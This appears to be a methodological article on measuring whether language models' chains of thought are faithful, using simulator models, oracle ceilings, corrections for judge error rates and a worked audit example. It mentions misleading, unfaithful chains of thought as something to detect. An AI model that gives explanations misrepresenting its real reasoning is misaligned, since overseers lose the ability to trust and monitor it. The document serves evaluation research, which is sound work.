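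On two sets of common-sense questions, a pretrained simulator responded much more strongly to changes in meaning than one trained from scratch. A simulator also needs a good command of language to read a chain of thought, so researchers can't just skip pretraining. Using NSG instead of the plain gain solves part of the problem, because a simulator that is always right when it is given the answer has an NSG of 100% whatever its baseline.

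To suppress people's prior knowledge, Chan and colleagues replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Five people then learned to predict the target's answers from the coded text. Seeing the target's answer raised accuracy by 72 points with the code and 52 points in plain English.

In a counterfactual test, researchers can add a sentence to the explanation saying how the target answers the changed question, then reword or reverse that sentence. A simulator whose predictions don't match the sentence isn't following the text. This check requires only answers the researchers already have, but it is easy to pass because the simulator can copy the stated answer without working one out from a reason.

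### The limit set by the target's randomness

Researchers can find out how many errors are due to the target's randomness by sampling its answers repeatedly and scoring an imaginary oracle that always predicts the most common one. If the target says yes in 18 of 20 attempts, the oracle is right 90% of the time on that question. Its average accuracy over all questions gives the highest NSG that any simulator can expect:

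NSG ceiling = (oracle accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

For the two models that Mayne and colleagues sampled, the ceilings of 77.8% and 91.0% translate into these error rates:

| Target model | Wrong predictions with explanations | Wrong predictions by the oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.9% | 2.6% | 16.3 points |

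Randomness could account for about a third of the remaining errors for Qwen but only a seventh for Gemma. So although the two models have nearly the same NSG, a larger share of the errors for Gemma is avoidable. The oracle doesn't use explanations, so it can't show whether the simulator or the explanation caused the avoidable errors.

Using too few samples overstates the oracle's accuracy. Suppose the target chooses between two answers at random, with equal probability, so that no simulator can expect to be right more than half the time. In five samples, the more common answer will make up 69% of the total on average, and the oracle will seem that accurate. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the most common answer from half of the samples and scoring it on the other half.

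### Guarding against shortcuts

Poché and colleagues end their study of simulators that bypass explanations with five recommendations.

**Researchers can include extra questions that the target gets wrong.** If a target is right on 90% of yes/no questions, a simulator that answers every question correctly will predict the target's answer 90% of the time. If half of the test questions are ones the target gets wrong, that simulator will predict its answer only 50% of the time. Some of the extra errors may be random answers that nobody could predict. The overall score also no longer measures the simulator's accuracy on ordinary questions, so researchers should report accuracy separately for the target's right and wrong answers.

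This method requires questions with known answers. *ALMANACS* instead addresses the problem by asking only questions that have no objective answer. If its questions had objective answers, an essay on calculus could help a simulator predict any model that is good at calculus, even if the essay contained nothing about that model.

Researchers can include a leakage baseline, an explanation that reveals useful information without describing how the target works, such as one that only names the hidden categories. For chains of thought, the baseline can be reasoning exchanged between models.

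**Researchers can use several simulators, report each one separately and favour the better ones.** An average can hide that one simulator gained while another lost. Favouring better models needs some care, though, because they are also better at solving the task themselves.

**Researchers can repeat the test often enough to reduce random error, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.** Each run in Poché and colleagues' study had only 20 predictions, so each one moved the score by 5 percentage points. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 10 points for 20 predictions and 5 for 100. Poché and colleagues therefore did 50 runs and combined them in groups of five, which gave 100 predictions per group. Effect size matters too because, with enough data, even a negligible gain becomes statistically significant.

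**Researchers can choose new or difficult tasks**, where a simulator can't rely as much on what it learned in training. The target may be less consistent on difficult tasks, so researchers should measure the ceiling again.

Researchers should also check the simulator's prompt. Poché and colleagues revised an earlier prompt by placing explanations next to the examples they referred to, describing importance in words and asking for one prediction at a time. Scores rose significantly for eight of ten types of prompt, although results in the old and new formats were closely correlated (0.87). Mayne and colleagues tested three versions of the target's prompt and found no significant effect, but this doesn't show how sensitive their simulators were to their own prompts.

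### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know how often a simulator errs, they can correct for it. Suppose a simulator labels each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Its sensitivity is the share of faithful chains that it labels faithful, and its specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that it labels unfaithful. If π is the true share of faithful chains, then

observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

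Suppose two simulators label the same chains of thought, 60% of which are faithful.

| Simulator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 52% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 69% |

Simulator A rejects many faithful chains, while B accepts many unfaithful ones. Someone who saw only the two results might think that they described different target models. Solving the equation for π removes the difference:

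π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.42/0.70 for A and 0.39/0.65 for B, both 60%. The correction comes from medicine, where *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the adjustment. The earlier formula for misreading is the special case in which sensitivity and specificity are equal.

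Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that judge other models' answers, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Lee and colleagues also show when an uncorrected rate is too high or too low. The observed and true rates are equal only at one point:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

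Simulator A's estimate matches the true rate when the true rate is 33%, and simulator B's does when it is 86%. Each simulator overstates the true rate below that level and understates it above.

Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled cases, which adds uncertainty. If they label m₁ faithful and m₀ unfaithful chains and run the simulator on n others, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

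√[observed(1 − observed)/n + π² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Running the simulator on more chains shrinks only the first term. With 100 labelled chains of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for simulator A would still extend about 7.5 points either side of 60%, however large n was. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but that example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most.

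### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes the judge does better than guessing. When J is small, minor errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result.

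Too few labels can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, only three of the labelled titles were missing, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The same judge can also be much more reliable with one target model than with another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using a judge's error rates on one model to correct another's results can even reverse the comparison between the models, as happened in one of Fiedler's tests.

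For example, suppose a simulator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on model X's chains of thought, but 0.95 and 0.70 on model Y's. If 60% of X's chains and 50% of Y's are faithful, the simulator labels 52% of X's and 62.5% of Y's as faithful. Correcting both figures with X's error rates gives 60% for X and 75% for Y. Y then appears to be 15 points more faithful than X, although it is 10 points less faithful.

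To avoid this, researchers need labelled cases from every target model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. Another type of correction never divides by J:

corrected rate = true rate in labelled cases + λ × (simulator's rate in all cases − simulator's rate in labelled cases)

The researchers choose λ to make the result as precise as possible. Fiedler found that this version works better when the judge is poor. However, it always needs labels from the model under study, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled cases are of a different kind from the rest.

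### Where the labels could come from

These methods all assume someone knows the right labels. Lee and colleagues treat human judgments as correct, which is reasonable when people are checking whether an answer is right. But a person who labels a chain of thought as faithful is only giving another interpretation of the text.

Researchers can get better labels by creating the cause themselves. They can plant a cue or, as Zaman and Srivastava did, insert a false fact by editing the model's parameters or prompt.

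But error rates measured on artificial cases may not hold for ordinary ones. Suppose a simulator has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both, but its specificity is 0.90 on planted cues and 0.70 on ordinary explanations, where omissions are harder to spot. If 60% of the ordinary explanations are faithful, the simulator labels 60% of them faithful, because its two kinds of error cancel. Correcting with the specificity from the planted cues raises the estimate to 71%, which makes it less accurate.

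Researchers can also have people label what each explanation implies about the target's answer to the counterfactual, rather than whether the explanation is faithful. People can judge this from the text, although they often disagree. The target's actual answer then shows whether the implication was correct. These labels help distinguish cases where the simulator misread an explanation from cases where the explanation was misleading, though they don't reveal what caused the original answer. The labellers should not see the simulator's prediction before they decide. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the labels towards that verdict.

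### An example of an audit

Suppose a team tests a target model's chains of thought on 1,000 yes/no counterfactuals. The simulator predicts 720 answers correctly without the chains and 790 with them, for a gain of 7 percentage points and an NSG of 25%. With the chains, 130 wrong predictions become right and 60 right ones become wrong. The standard error of the gain is √(130 + 60 − 70²/1,000)/1,000, or about 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3 to 9.7 points and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

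The team first checks whether the simulator follows the text. They take 200 of the chains and add a sentence to each stating the target's actual answer, and the simulator predicts 196 of the answers correctly. When the team reverses the stated answers, 192 predictions match the reversed versions.

Next, the team samples the target 20 times on each counterfactual, using half the answers to choose the oracle's prediction and half to score it. The oracle is right 93% of the time, which puts the NSG ceiling at 0.21/0.28, or 75%. The simulator was right on 79% of the counterfactuals.

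To investigate the other errors, three people read the chains of thought for 200 randomly chosen counterfactuals without seeing the simulator's predictions. They note which answer, if any, each chain implies, and agree on an implied answer in 160 cases. The simulator predicted 158 of the 200 answers correctly, and its 42 errors fall into three groups.

| Source of the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The simulator correctly read a misleading chain of thought | 20 |
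| The simulator misread an accurate chain of thought | 12 |
| The people did not agree on an implied answer | 10 |

The simulator also misread four misleading chains and was right by accident, which brings its misreadings to 16 of the 160 clear cases (10%). A simulator that read every chain correctly would have been right in 136 of those cases (85%), while this one was right in 128 (80%). Because the team counted misreadings of both accurate and misleading chains, it doesn't have to assume that they are equally common in the two groups. The errors were also lopsided, since in 13 of the 16 the simulator predicted a change where the chain implied none.

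The team then replaces each chain of thought with one from another model that gave the same original answer. The simulator gets 775 predictions right, 15 fewer than with the target's own chains. It is right only with the target's chain in 50 cases and only with the other model's chain in 35, so the difference is 1.5 points, give or take 1.8. The team has good evidence that the chains help this simulator, but not that the target's own chains help more than another model's. The team would need about 3,000 counterfactuals for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

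Finally, a stronger simulator improves from 800 correct predictions to 830, a gain of 3 points and an NSG of 15%. The team reports each simulator's result separately because the average gain of 5 points would not accurately describe either one.

A paper that uses a simulator should report:

- the simulator's exact version and prompt, and whether it reasons before predicting;
- how the researchers chose the counterfactuals, and whether a simulator helped to choose them;
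- accuracy with and without explanations for each pair of simulator and target, with confidence intervals and the numbers of predictions corrected and spoiled;
- the results for explanations of known quality and for substitute explanations;
- the oracle ceiling and the number of samples behind it;
- the simulator's error rates in each direction for each target model, with the number of labelled cases and the source of the labels.
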